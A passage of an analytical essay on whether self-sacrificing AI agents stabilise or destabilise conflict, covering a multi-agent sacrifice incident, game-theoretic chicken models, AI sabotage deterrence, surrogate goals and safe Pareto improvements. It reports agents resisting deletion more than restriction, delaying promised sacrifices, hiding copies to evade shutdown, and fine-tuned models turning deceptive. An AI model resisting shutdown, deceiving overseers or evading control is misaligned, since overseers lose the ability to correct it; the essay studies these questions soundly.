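Reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behavior, would discourage volunteering for the experiment if each agent were rewarded for its own score, but encourage it if every agent were rewarded for the group's total. Volunteering would then raise the expected total whenever it raised the others' chances above 25 percent. If the tasks were easy, volunteering would lower the total, because five agents that each succeed 90 percent of the time would average 4.5 successes, and four agents can achieve at most 4.

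This fits the incident quite well because many of the tasks were impossible, so the agents had little to lose by cooperating. OpenAI trains some of its agents to work in teams and believes that this training led other agents to look for ways to collaborate. But it is not publicly known whether that training rewarded agents for the group's total. The agents in the incident did not share a score, so any such habit must have carried over from earlier training.

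Cassel and colleagues suggest that the agents may have regarded the whole group as their "self" rather than seeing themselves as helping others. Losing one member would then be a small loss to a self that would continue. This resembles identity fusion in people.

An agent might also sacrifice itself without any concern for others. Suppose the five agents could agree to choose the volunteer by lottery. Before the draw, each would have a four-in-five chance of benefiting from the sacrifice, and those who benefit have a 50 percent chance of solving their task, so each agent's overall chance would be 40 percent. That is twice its chance without the lottery, so even a selfish agent should want to join. An agent that reasons in terms of advance commitments might then make the sacrifice even without a lottery, because it would have agreed to one.

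The difficulty comes after the draw, when the loser still has a 20 percent chance if it backs out and none if it keeps its word. Training that rewards each agent for its own score will strengthen backing out, and common reinforcement learning methods seem to push agents in this direction. The agents in the incident also had no way to bind themselves, and the recruiters did not choose volunteers at random. Rehm's results also suggest this difficulty, since models often accepted a rule that might remove an unnamed agent but seldom accepted the rule once it named them. KAM1196A's appeal to fairness is the best evidence for the commitment explanation, but that agent had made an actual promise and still tried to delay.

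Obedience explains some cases more simply. Language models learn to follow instructions, and an agent may treat an assignment from another agent like one from a user. A researcher who spoke to the investigators suggested that training agents to collaborate could have had this effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro's walk into the poison shows how far an agent may go in following an instruction. The 91 percent on Rehm's ballot may also partly reflect obedience to the note. Obedience does not explain why some agents volunteered before the recruiting began, or why 49903 weighed the gain to others against its own risk and withdrew.

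Many volunteers also believed they had little to lose. Suppose an experiment would produce ten extra successes among the other agents. An agent with a 50 percent chance of passing should volunteer only if it values another agent's success at more than 5 percent of its own. If its chance of passing is 2 percent, that threshold falls to 0.2 percent. The recruiters seem to have understood this, because they looked for agents near the end of their budgets and told them their scores were already lost.

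Having nothing to lose can't fully explain why the agents volunteered, because an agent that cared only about its own score would still have had no reason to help. The volunteers must have had at least a slight inclination to help or obey, which was enough because their prospects were poor. This inclination could have come from training on a shared reward, training to follow instructions, or training on human writing that praises self-sacrifice. An experiment could help distinguish these explanations by keeping the request the same and varying how many other agents would benefit. An agent that was merely obeying would volunteer equally often regardless of how many benefited.

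### A lost score and a lost life

AI agents will sometimes give themselves up for others, but the same model may volunteer or refuse depending on the wording of its instructions and its role in the group. Self-sacrifice is therefore more accurately described as a model's behavior in a particular situation rather than a fixed trait of the model. A developer who wanted the behavior to be reliable would have to train for it and test it under many conditions.

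The agents in the Hugging Face incident also gave up much less than a life. Each run was going to end soon anyway, and the model would continue to exist with all its other copies. An agent that gives up a 2 percent chance of passing a test for its peers' success has not shown that it would accept having its weights deleted. Agents in Zhang and colleagues' trials blocked the outcome twice as often when they faced deletion as when they faced a restriction, so they seem to respond to the difference.

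The closest evidence about death comes from the version of Rehm's ballot that combined the duty note with a warning that the removed agent would not survive long. Models still approved their own removal 74 percent of the time. But this was a single answer to a hypothetical question, and the approval would have saved the other four agents. Carrying out a self-destructive threat usually harms others as well, and a model that would die to feed its group might refuse to cause that harm.

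## Whether self-sacrificing AI agents would stabilize or destabilize conflict

In a conflict with a rival over a network or a border, an agent might have to give up much more than a test score, or it might lose almost nothing while its owner lost a great deal. Unlike a dead soldier, an agent may resume from a backup a minute later.

### What an AI agent can lose

| What a disaster destroys | What the agent loses | What may survive |
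|---|---|---|
| One running copy | Its unfinished task and anything it learned since the last backup | The model and its other copies |
| Every copy and backup | Its ability to pursue its goals | People or other agents with the same goals |
| The owner, or whatever the agent was protecting | The point of its work | The agent itself |

An agent that puts no value on its own continuation can still have a large disaster loss, because it can't work toward its goals once it is gone. Suppose an agent values the success of a long project at 90. Losing one copy lowers the chance of success by one percentage point, a loss of 0.9. Losing every copy lowers the chance from 80 to 30 percent, a loss of 45. In the game of chicken, the agent's critical risk is 73 percent if only one copy is in danger and 14.5 percent if all of them are, although its values are the same in both cases. If others would finish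 the project just as well without it, the agent loses nothing even if every copy is lost.

Sacrificing a copy is therefore weak evidence of resolve. If an owner loses 0.01 by replacing a copy and stands to gain 8 by bluffing, the owner could destroy hundreds of copies and still come out ahead. An opponent would learn more by asking what the owner stands to lose.

Making an AI agent indifferent to its own survival may put other people in more danger, because an opponent who can't coerce the agent by threatening to delete it can threaten its goals instead. For example, if an agent cares only about a hospital's patients, an extortionist can threaten the patients.

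Developers disagree about whether AI systems can be harmed. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) contrasts Microsoft's code, which describes the company's AI as "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare, with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which leaves the question open. The answer matters for ethics, but bargaining depends on what the agent chooses, and a chess program protects its king whether or not it feels anything. Agents may also form their own views about what their ending means. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes swarms that investigated their own mortality in the summer of 2026.

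### Three designs

A developer could build an agent that accepts shutdown by its overseers, one that sacrifices itself for its group, or one that carries out its threats however much that harms it. All three might look equally fearless to an opponent.

| | Accepts shutdown | Gives itself up for its group | Carries out its threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can credibly threaten | What its overseers would let it do | To spend itself defending the group | Anything its maker bound it to do, including mutual ruin |
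| What still deters it | Whatever deters its overseers | Harm to the group | Nothing, once someone crosses the line |
| Who controls it | Whoever holds the overseers' authority | Whoever it believes speaks for the group | Whoever sets the threat, until someone crosses the line |

Microsoft's draft code, published on September 14, 2026, is a current example of the shutdown-based approach. According to BNN Bloomberg, it would require the company's AI never to resist correction or shutdown and to treat any violation of the code as a failure. Microsoft planned to train its models on the code after six weeks of public comment. *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей* (Сизов, 2026) quotes a clause forbidding the models to use deception, collusion or similar means to stop "authorized" people or systems from steering them, changing them or switching them off.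 The code also flatly prohibits cyberattacks and takes priority over users' wishes.

An agent that followed this code would have little leverage of its own, because its opponent would in effect be facing the overseer who can stop it. This is true only while the overseer is watching. If the contest ends within a few seconds, the agent decides alone, and if its training has also made it care little about its own continuation, the opponent may be facing an agent that almost never yields.

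An opponent could also exploit the agent's obedience to authorized orders. Stealing the overseers' credentials and switching the agent off may be easier than fighting it. An agent that can't tell whether an order is genuine must risk either obeying an impostor or disobeying its owner.

An agent devoted to a group has great leverage when a disaster would destroy only the agent, and very little when it would also destroy the group. If the agent counts its own destruction as a loss of 2, its critical risk, the highest chance of disaster it would accept rather than back down, is 67 percent. If the disaster would also destroy the group, at a loss of 90, its critical risk is 8 percent. Such an agent would be hard to intimidate as a guard, but its threat to set off a doomsday device would be unconvincing because the device would destroy the group too.

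An owner may have trouble controlling an agent that sacrifices itself for its group, because the agent decides who belongs to the group. In the Hugging Face incident, agents accepted sacrifices when urged to by a coordinator that no human had appointed. An agent might count every copy of its model as part of its group, including copies working for a rival, and leave out its owner.

The effect on conflict of an agent that carries out its threats depends a lot on how its developer gets it to do so. In a game of chicken with payoffs of −90 for disaster, 2 for yielding and 10 for winning, a developer could reward the agent for carrying out a threat. The reward would have to exceed 92 to make disaster better than yielding, but above 100 the agent would prefer disaster to winning. It would then hope that its opponent resisted, and might provoke resistance, so nobody could trust its assurances.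 A penalty for backing down works better, because any penalty above 92 makes the agent stand firm, and the agent still prefers that its opponent comply, however large the penalty.

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests a possible use for self-sacrificing AI agents. He proposes a public agreement that anyone who gains an advantage by breaking an AI treaty should suffer more than the advantage was worth. If breaking the treaty brings a gain of 10 and the offender has an even chance of escaping punishment, a punishment of 10 still leaves the offender 5 ahead on average. The punishment has to exceed 20 to make cheating unprofitable. Manheim intends the agreement partly to tell any future superintelligence how to respond if cheating created it. The superintelligence would then have to punish its own maker, who would have a strong incentive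 to train it not to.

### How they could make conflict safer

Leaders rush the decision to retaliate partly because they fear an attack will kill them or destroy their weapons within half an hour, before they can tell whether the alarm is real. An agent that doesn't mind being hit, and has copies that can retaliate later, can wait for proof. The irrevocable system in the earlier example had an 11 percent chance of firing by mistake within ten years. If waiting a day would expose 99 out of 100 false alarms, that chance would fall to about 0.12 percent. An adversary gains nothing from the delay as long as it expects retaliation to come eventually.

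This patience depends on having copies and weapons that would survive an attack. A human government with well-protected submarines can also wait, but the agent is more certain to respond because it won't lose its nerve after an attack.

Fear also gives each side a reason to strike first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this as a game in which human authorities can trust a powerful AI system or act against it first, and the system can cooperate or fight. The game has one stable outcome in which neither side attacks and another in which both do. The system has more reason to fight if it expects the humans to attack. An agent that accepted shutdown would not have this reason to fight, because it would not fear being shut down.

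Under Ellsberg's formula, the agent also has to care about someone else. In the earlier example, peace was worth 0, striking first −30 and being struck first −90. Suppose harm to people the agent cares about accounts for 20 of the 30 and 10 of the 90, and damage to the agent itself accounts for the rest. If the agent stops minding damage to itself, striking first is worth −20 and being struck first is worth −10, so it never strikes first. An agent that cared about nobody would not fear being struck, but it would not mind retaliation either, so it would lose a reason not to strike first.

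Agents that don't fear destruction are also poor targets for extortion. Suppose an extortionist gains 8 from each victim who complies and loses 2 each time it punishes one who refuses. Extortion is then worthwhile only if more than 20 percent of victims comply. If fewer do, the extortionist does better by leaving everyone alone, which also protects the agents that would have given in, provided it can't tell them from those that would refuse. It could avoid the loss of 2 by not carrying out its threats, but victims would eventually stop believing them.

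Self-sacrificing agents could make wars easier to end. A ruler who expects to be executed after a defeat has a reason to keep fighting a war he has already lost. An agent that accepts shutdown has no such reason, and its owner can offer to switch it off as part of a settlement.

### How they could make it more dangerous

An opponent facing an AI agent that doesn't fear destruction has to threaten the agent's owner instead. If the owner is hard to identify or has lost control of the agent, the opponent has the same reason to attack first that a government has when the threat of retaliation can't deter its enemy.

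Owners may also take more risks when they have only agents to lose. Suppose that probing a rival's defenses gains a state 1.5 on average, but has a 1 percent chance of starting a war in which it would lose 90, an expected loss of 0.9. If the probe also has a 20 percent chance of losing a human crew that the state values at 10, the expected loss rises to 2.9 and the state does not probe. If an agent valued at 0.5 replaces the crew, the expected loss is only 1.0 and the probe becomes worthwhile. Fifty such probes carry about a 40 percent chance of war.

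Competition among owners has a similar effect. In a simple model, agents from a large population meet in random pairs to play the game of chicken. Some never yield, the rest always yield, and owners copy whichever kind is doing better. The table shows each kind's average payoff when disaster means a loss of 90 or 10 for the agent's owner.

| Share of never-yielders | Yielder's result | Never-yielder's result, if disaster costs 90 | Never-yielder's result, if disaster costs 10 |
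|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.97 | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| 5.2% | 4.85 | 4.85 | 8.97 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 29.4% | 4.12 | −19.4 | 4.12 |

When never-yielders are rare, they nearly always win, so more owners adopt them and they meet one another more often. The two kinds of agent do equally well when never-yielders make up 5.2 percent of agents if an owner loses 90 in a disaster, and 29.4 percent if the owner loses 10. These rates match the mixed equilibrium described earlier, so the smaller loss again raises disasters from 0.27 to 8.7 percent of meetings. Owners end up worse off because disasters become more than thirty times as frequent, which outweighs the smaller loss in each one.

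The agents' feelings about destruction do not affect this result. The never-yielders stand firm in both versions, and the difference comes entirely from how much their owners lose. Backups, insurance, or a disaster that mostly hurts other people could each lower the owner's loss from 90 to 10. If each disaster harms other people as much as before, the total harm to them will be more than thirty times as great.

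Teaching ordinary agents to recognize never-yielders would not prevent these disasters, because the yielders already give way. The disasters happen when two never-yielders meet.

### The same model on both sides

Two rival companies may use agents that run on the same model. If those agents never yield, every confrontation between them ends in disaster. Developers could cause this by accident, because a single update to a popular model might stop millions of agents from ever yielding before any owner had seen the results.

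Owners who see the results have a reason to avoid a model that never yields. If they lose 90 in a disaster and at least 5 percent of the model's encounters are with its own copies, never yielding brings no advantage, even while the model is rare. If they lose 10, the threshold is 25 percent. A popular model that never yields would therefore lose customers, but only after some of them had suffered disasters.

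Whether similarity is dangerous also depends on the game. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests models on safety scenarios based on classic games, includes a negotiation over limits on autonomous weapons. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate its program, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limit. Two copies that both choose the limit do well in that scenario, but two copies that both stand firm in chicken are ruined.

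Copies of a more flexible model could be safer than strangers if each realizes that the other will reason as it does, because they are then in effect choosing one policy for both. A model trained to keep its threats could not take advantage of this. With a disaster loss of 90, the copies' best policy is to stand firm about 1 percent of the time, which leads to disaster in about 0.01 percent of meetings. With a loss of 10, their best policy is to stand firm about 6 percent of the time, which leads to disaster in 0.35 percent of meetings instead of 8.7 percent.

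### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) provides a more concrete setting for these arguments. It describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for preventing a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks and go as far as missile strikes on data centers. The threat of sabotage should deter states from making such a bid.

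Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states would threaten sabotage in any case, and that the right measures could turn these threats into stable deterrence.

At the lower levels of escalation, states don't have to risk destruction. A state that would rather hack a rival's data center than live under that rival's domination is giving a warning in Schelling's sense. The danger grows if hacking fails. Suppose a state values stopping the project at 0, letting it succeed at −50 and a nuclear war at −90. It would order a missile strike as long as the chance of nuclear war was below 56 percent. If it considered domination as bad as nuclear war, it would accept any risk. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red"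 and warn that a similar attitude could lead officials to risk losing control of their own AI to avoid falling behind.

Self-sacrificing agents could make this contest more stable or less. A project run by agents that accept shutdown would be easier to stop, and the joint off-switches that Hendrycks and colleagues discuss would probably need such agents. An agent devoted to its country might instead make its project harder to stop by hiding copies of itself in many places and giving up some to protect the rest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threats of ballistic attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

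A government might also let an agent watch for bids for dominance and sabotage them automatically. This would make the threat more certain, but the agent would need good information. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the proposal assumes. Suppose 2 percent of large AI projects are bids for dominance, and the agent detects 90 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of harmless projects. About 73 percent of its attacks would then hit harmless projects. Missed bids would also weaken deterrence. If a state gains 90 from achieving dominance and loses 10 if its project is sabotaged, it will try unless its chance of being caught is at least 90 percent.

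In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford is skeptical of deterrence through mutual sabotage. One reason for doubt is that sabotage destroys much less than nuclear retaliation does. *Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence would probably slow AI progress but not stop it permanently. A sabotaged project, like a deleted copy of an agent, may be able to restart from a backup, and a state that expects this has less reason to be deterred.

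Under MAIM, too, demonstrating more resolve is sometimes a mistake. In the models in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), State B may attack State A because it fears what A would do with powerful AI. A tries to prevent an attack by signaling that it would not use its advantage against B's sovereignty. B then decides whether to attack. If it doesn't, A obtains the advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. The signal A sent partly determines how much it would gain by doing so.

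An AI agent that would shut itself down if ordered to dominate other countries could provide such a signal. Suppose B would lose 50 if A exploited its advantage, and 10 by attacking first. B should attack if it thinks the chance of exploitation is above 20 percent. Even if B is sure that A would give the order, it can hold back as long as it believes the agent is at least 80 percent likely to refuse. Here self-sacrifice lends credibility to a promise of restraint rather than to a threat. But if the agent also accepts correction, as Microsoft's draft code would require, A could retrain it to obey. B would need some assurance that A couldn't do this secretly.

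### When each case holds

The argument that self-sacrificing agents stabilize conflict is most convincing when the agents only defend something and make no further demands. Their opponents must know what would provoke them and believe that holding back is safe. Enough copies of the agents and enough of their weapons must be able to survive an attack that the agents can wait rather than strike first. The agents must also care about the people a war would harm. If a human can still stop them, that person needs enough time to do so and enough at stake to want to.

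Self-sacrificing agents are more likely to destabilize conflict when their owners use them to make demands, lose little if a threat fails, and can't stop an agent once it has begun. The risk is greater still if agents that never yield are common, or if both sides use a popular model with this disposition. Opponents are also more likely to attack first if they can't identify an agent's owner or can't tell a defensive agent from an aggressive one.

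Both sets of conditions come from formal models and analogies with human conflict. In those models, an agent that accepts its own destruction is less dangerous as long as its owner still fears the disaster and can call the agent off, but owners who want leverage are tempted to give up that power.

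## Ways to keep threats credible and make their failure less destructive

An owner who won't give up the leverage of a threat may still want a failed threat to do less damage. Several proposals would leave each side's demands unchanged and change only what happens when nobody yields. Others would make promises of restraint easier to believe, or train agents to sacrifice themselves only for certain purposes.

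### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a harmless goal added to an agent to draw threats away from what it really cares about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies worst-case risks from AI.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has handed the decision to an AI agent and made it care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This would cost her the same, and the agent is just as likely to give in, but if it refuses and she burns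 the money, Bob loses nothing.

Suppose the agent gives in 60 percent of the time. If Bob leaves, Alice gains 8 and he loses 8. Alice loses 2 if she carries out either threat, and Bob would lose 30 from the advertisements.

| | Alice's average result | Bob's average result |
|---|---|---|
| She threatens to run advertisements | 4.0 | −16.8 |
| She threatens to burn money | 4.0 | −4.8 |

Alice does equally well with either threat, so she has no reason to switch from threatening advertisements to threatening to burn money. Bob can give her a reason by making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the advertisement threat. If the agent gives in to that threat only 59 percent of the time, Alice averages 3.9 by making it and 4.0 by threatening to burn money.

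Alice also has to believe that the agent minds the burning. Bob himself doesn't mind it, and he would save another 4.8 if the agent secretly ignored the substitute threat. If Alice suspects that the agent ignores it, she will go back to the advertisements.

If a threat is self-destructive, a substitute threat has to harm the threatener as much as the original would. Someone who threatens to blow up an office with himself inside could threaten to blow himself up in an empty field instead. A surrogate goal could therefore protect the target and bystanders, but not the threatener. It would not help against a spiteful threatener, who wants the target to suffer.

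### Testing surrogate goals on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a substitute. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory, or it will spread damaging rumors about him. In the substitute version, it will burn its own money. The researchers tried four ways of making a model respond to both threats alike:

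- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, or further training, taught the model to answer substitute threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- A three-step method used separate conversations. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a substitute threat, then rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original.
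- The last method was the same, but with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The separate conversations matter because a model that knows only money will burn may be less willing to give in.

The researchers also checked whether the models started protecting money when nobody had made a threat, using 1,216 further scenarios.

| Method | Match between responses to the two threats | Approximate change in behavior when there was no threat |
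|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse | Just over 5 points if the model reasoned first, over 10 if not |
| Fine-tuning | Best | 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The three-step method also had little or no effect on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of these tests, apparently because the model refused more questions.

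The researchers used models that are now old. They fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, and tested the other methods on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite threats so often that the three-step method produced answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The models' ordinary behavior was also partly artificial. In early trials, some never gave in to threats and others gave in even to pointless ones, so the researchers wrote instructions to make them more discriminating.

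The tests covered only the target's side, so they don't show whether a threatener would trust a surrogate goal enough to aim at it. Real conflicts also offer more choices than giving in or refusing. Bob could answer negative advertisements with positive ones, but the equivalent response to burning money is unclear.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) defines the term for players who delegate a game to representatives. New instructions to the representatives are a safe Pareto improvement if every player is certain to do at least as well as under the old ones, so the players don't have to estimate how the representatives would have played.

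In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it.

| | B refrains | B demands |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **A demands** | 2, 0 | −3, −3 |

These are the results if both countries raise armies, and if both make demands, they go to war. A country could instead send only its leader, but raising an army is better for it whatever the other country does.

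The two parliaments can agree to forbid armies and to reward their commissions as if two unarmed demands were worth −3 to each. The commissions then face the same payoff table as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, there is no war, and each country actually gets 1. The other results stay the same.

In the game's mixed equilibrium, each commission demands the desert one time in four, war follows in about 6 percent of cases, and each country averages 0.75. The new instructions raise that average to 1. But the parliaments can accept them without knowing these figures, because no possible outcome gets worse.

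Each parliament has to make its instructions depend on the other's, or one country could send an army against an unarmed neighbor. The commissions also have to treat a harmless clash as if it were a war, but people might take more risks once they knew nobody would die. An AI agent might follow that rule more consistently, but the other side would need evidence that it would.

The desert example depends on a harmless option that neither side would normally choose, which is to send a leader without an army. An ordinary game of chicken has no such option. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) suggest bringing in an outside investor. In their version of chicken, each side loses 9 if both stand firm. In every other outcome, the two sides' payoffs total 6. If only one side yields, it gets 1 and the other gets 5, and if both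 yield, each gets 3.

The players make their choices only on paper. If both choose to stand firm, they take a safe outcome worth 6 between them and together pay the investor 24, which leaves each with −9, as if they had crashed. In the mixed equilibrium, each player stands firm one time in six, so both do so once in 36 games on average. The investor should therefore be willing to pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67, in advance for the contract. The players split that money, so each gains 0.33 whatever happens.

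The scheme replaces a crash with a debt that hurts just as much. Two companies might settle a price war this way, but no government could pay a sum equivalent to the harm of a nuclear war. The scheme also requires that neither side can refuse to pay. And the two sides may disagree about which improvement to adopt, particularly when payments let one side take more of the gain.

### Where incompatible demands become fixed

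These arrangements must be in place before the conflict starts. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) divides bargaining into two phases. In the first, the agents restrict what they will later accept, decide how much to learn about each other, and prepare. This phase ends when each knows which program, or full set of conditional instructions, the other has committed to. In the second phase, they either agree on a division or find their demands incompatible and turn to their outside options, which may include war.

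Commitments made in the first phase may already make the conflict in the second unavoidable. In a commitment race, for example, two agents might each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource. Alice might even shut off news of Bob's commitments to show him that he can't influence her by committing early, and Bob might do the same.

An agent could promise to lower its demand if it clashed with the other agent's, but the other agent could exploit that promise by asking for more. Renegotiation tries to avoid this by leaving both demands unchanged. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives the example of two AIs bargaining over the values of a more powerful successor. A demands half, while B demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. If both use renegotiation programs, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but then each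 tries to take over without using a doomsday device. In another version, they would fight a simulated war and honor the result.

### Why agents might agree to renegotiate

Making failure less destructive tempts agents to take more risks. Suppose renegotiation guaranteed each side at least 2 in the earlier game of chicken, the same as yielding alone. Neither side could then do worse by standing firm than by yielding, and the critical risk would rise from 8 to 100 percent. If A always stood firm as a result, B might get only 2 from every meeting, compared with an average of 4.85 in the mixed equilibrium, and would have good reason not to take part.

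DiGiovanni proposes that an agent make the same demands as it would if its opponent had refused to renegotiate. An agent can also withhold the softer outcome from opponents who demand more because it is on offer. Those opponents would then lose the benefit that tempted them to demand more.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), which DiGiovanni wrote with Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé, gives conditions under which each agent would choose renegotiation out of self-interest. No agent would then do worse than if it had conceded everything. In the game of chicken, each agent would get at least 2 instead of −90.

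The proof assumes that agents commit independently and can verify how their opponents would have acted in other circumstances. It also assumes that agents don't expect their willingness to renegotiate to make opponents who refuse to renegotiate bargain harder. DiGiovanni's agenda notes that such opponents might do so if they judge an agent only by whether it renegotiates at all. One of the paper's procedures also makes its offer unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation. DiGiovanni thinks this is easy to fix but has not confirmed it.

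A self-sacrificing agent that considers disaster no worse than yielding has little reason to renegotiate for a less destructive outcome, unless it cares about others whom the disaster would harm. Its owner may have a much stronger reason, and would have to build the willingness to renegotiate into the agent from the start.

DiGiovanni expects capable AI systems to adopt such improvements by default but thinks early mistakes could prevent this. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system from changing its goals without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal.

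### Revealing secrets only under agreed conditions

DiGiovanni's bargaining model leaves out private information, which can cause war even when both sides would prefer a deal. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that can't prove its strength without exposing a weakness.

Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 1, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. B would win with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so it expects 0.6 from war if strong and 0.2 if weak. If A thinks the chance that B is strong is below two-thirds, its best offer is 0.2. A strong B will reject this and fight. Both would do better if B took 0.7 of the territory and left A 0.3, because they expect only 0.6 and 0.2 from that war.

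B could invite inspectors to see its army, but they would also discover its weak point. If B would lose 0.3 in a surprise attack there, a peaceful share of 0.7 would leave it with only 0.4, less than it expects from war. B therefore keeps the inspectors out.

Conditional disclosure means revealing the information only to a side that has already made a suitable commitment. B's program admits the inspectors if A's program has committed to offer a strong B 0.7 and to leave the weak point alone, and otherwise reveals nothing. A can't misuse what it learns, because it bound itself before learning it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that programs of this kind can support any feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure while the others were punishing it.

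Disclosing an AI agent's weights can show that the agent will stand firm, but it can also reveal which messages would make it back down. If agents could safely prove that they never yield, any agent that offered no proof would appear to be bluffing.

The proof also relies on programs that reliably punish anyone who breaks the agreement. Such programs could make threats irrevocable too. In 2023, DiGiovanni and Clifton said current systems lacked these abilities and presented their result as an upper limit on cooperation.

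### Proving restraint

A state that might gain overwhelming power from AI has to convince its rivals that it won't use that power against them. *Demonstrating Restraint* distinguishes four kinds of costly signal.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops |
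| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a foreign base |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers some or all of the money by keeping its promise | A deposit held by a third party |

Costs that don't depend on what the state does later are a poor sign of restraint. Suppose a state could avoid an attack by paying 20. Avoiding the attack is worth 90 to a state that intends to dominate its rivals and 10 to one that only wants to develop AI in peace, so only the aggressive state would pay.

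A better option is a deposit of 100 that the state loses only if it attacks. The state gets its money back if it stays peaceful, but would end up 10 behind if it attacked. However, AI might make the state so rich that it no longer cares about the deposit. Its leaders or their intentions could also change once domination became possible.

A state could instead remove its option to attack by building AI systems that lack the necessary abilities or refuse to use them even when ordered to. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls such steps "foreclosure guarantees". Rivals would have to verify how the known systems behave and rule out secret ones. Even if a system refused to take part in an attack, it might invent technology that the state could use to attack without the system's help. The restraint would also have to carry over to each system's successors, and making it permanent could prevent people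 from correcting a mistake.

Partial reassurance may be enough to prevent an attack. In the earlier example, a rival should attack if it thinks the chance of exploitation is above 20 percent. Suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that AI will give the other state overwhelming power, and a 50 percent chance that the state would then exploit the rival. The overall chance of exploitation is 25 percent. If modest measures reduced the second figure to 35 percent, the overall chance would fall to 17.5 percent and the rival should hold back. One such measure would be to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave.

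### Limiting sacrifice by its purpose

A developer might also try to train an agent that accepts loss to refuse an order or stand down, but never to carry out a threat. For example, it would let its owner delete it rather than help with an illegal attack, but it would not destroy itself to punish an enemy. No published experiment appears to have tested this proposal.

In a game of chicken, self-sacrifice is hard to separate from carrying out a threat, because a driver does both by refusing to swerve. One possible rule is that an AI agent may accept harm that others do to it but may not cause harm that it would otherwise avoid causing. Under this rule, it could block a road, as Gandhi's followers blocked the railways, and leave the other side to decide whether to stop, but it could not drive toward an opponent.

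An owner could get around this rule by connecting the agent to a separate program that retaliates whenever someone deletes the agent. The agent would only be accepting its own deletion, but the program would still carry out the threat. To prevent this, the agent would have to refuse to take part in such arrangements, but it might not know about them.

Training might not keep the two kinds of sacrifice separate. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, as summarized in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*. The models began giving malicious advice and behaving deceptively in unrelated situations, and their answers were misaligned in up to half of cases. By analogy, training an agent to die for a good cause might make it more willing to die for any cause.

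Researchers have had some success in limiting this kind of spread. One method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, then leaves it out when the model is used. In one simple test, where Spanish was the unwanted trait, a model trained on answers in capitalized Spanish learned to use capitals but still answered in English. Similar instructions could still bring out the unwanted trait later, though a newer version of the method reduced this effect to the level of a model trained on clean data. These methods might help separate the two kinds of sacrifice, but the experiments tested traits very different from a willingness to die.

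A fair test would use pairs of scenarios, one in which the agent's sacrifice would stop an attack and one in which it would carry out a threat, with the same loss to the agent and the same people benefiting in both. Researchers would also have to test agents under pressure from their owners, who may want the threat carried out.

Under the proposal, the agent could no longer deter attacks by threatening retaliation. Suppose an attacker gains 10 if nobody retaliates and loses 90 if somebody does. The attacker should hold back if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 10 percent. If it sees a 15 percent chance that human leaders would retaliate, it should hold back even if the agent is restrained. If it puts that chance at 5 percent, a restrained agent would not prevent the attack, but an agent certain to retaliate would.

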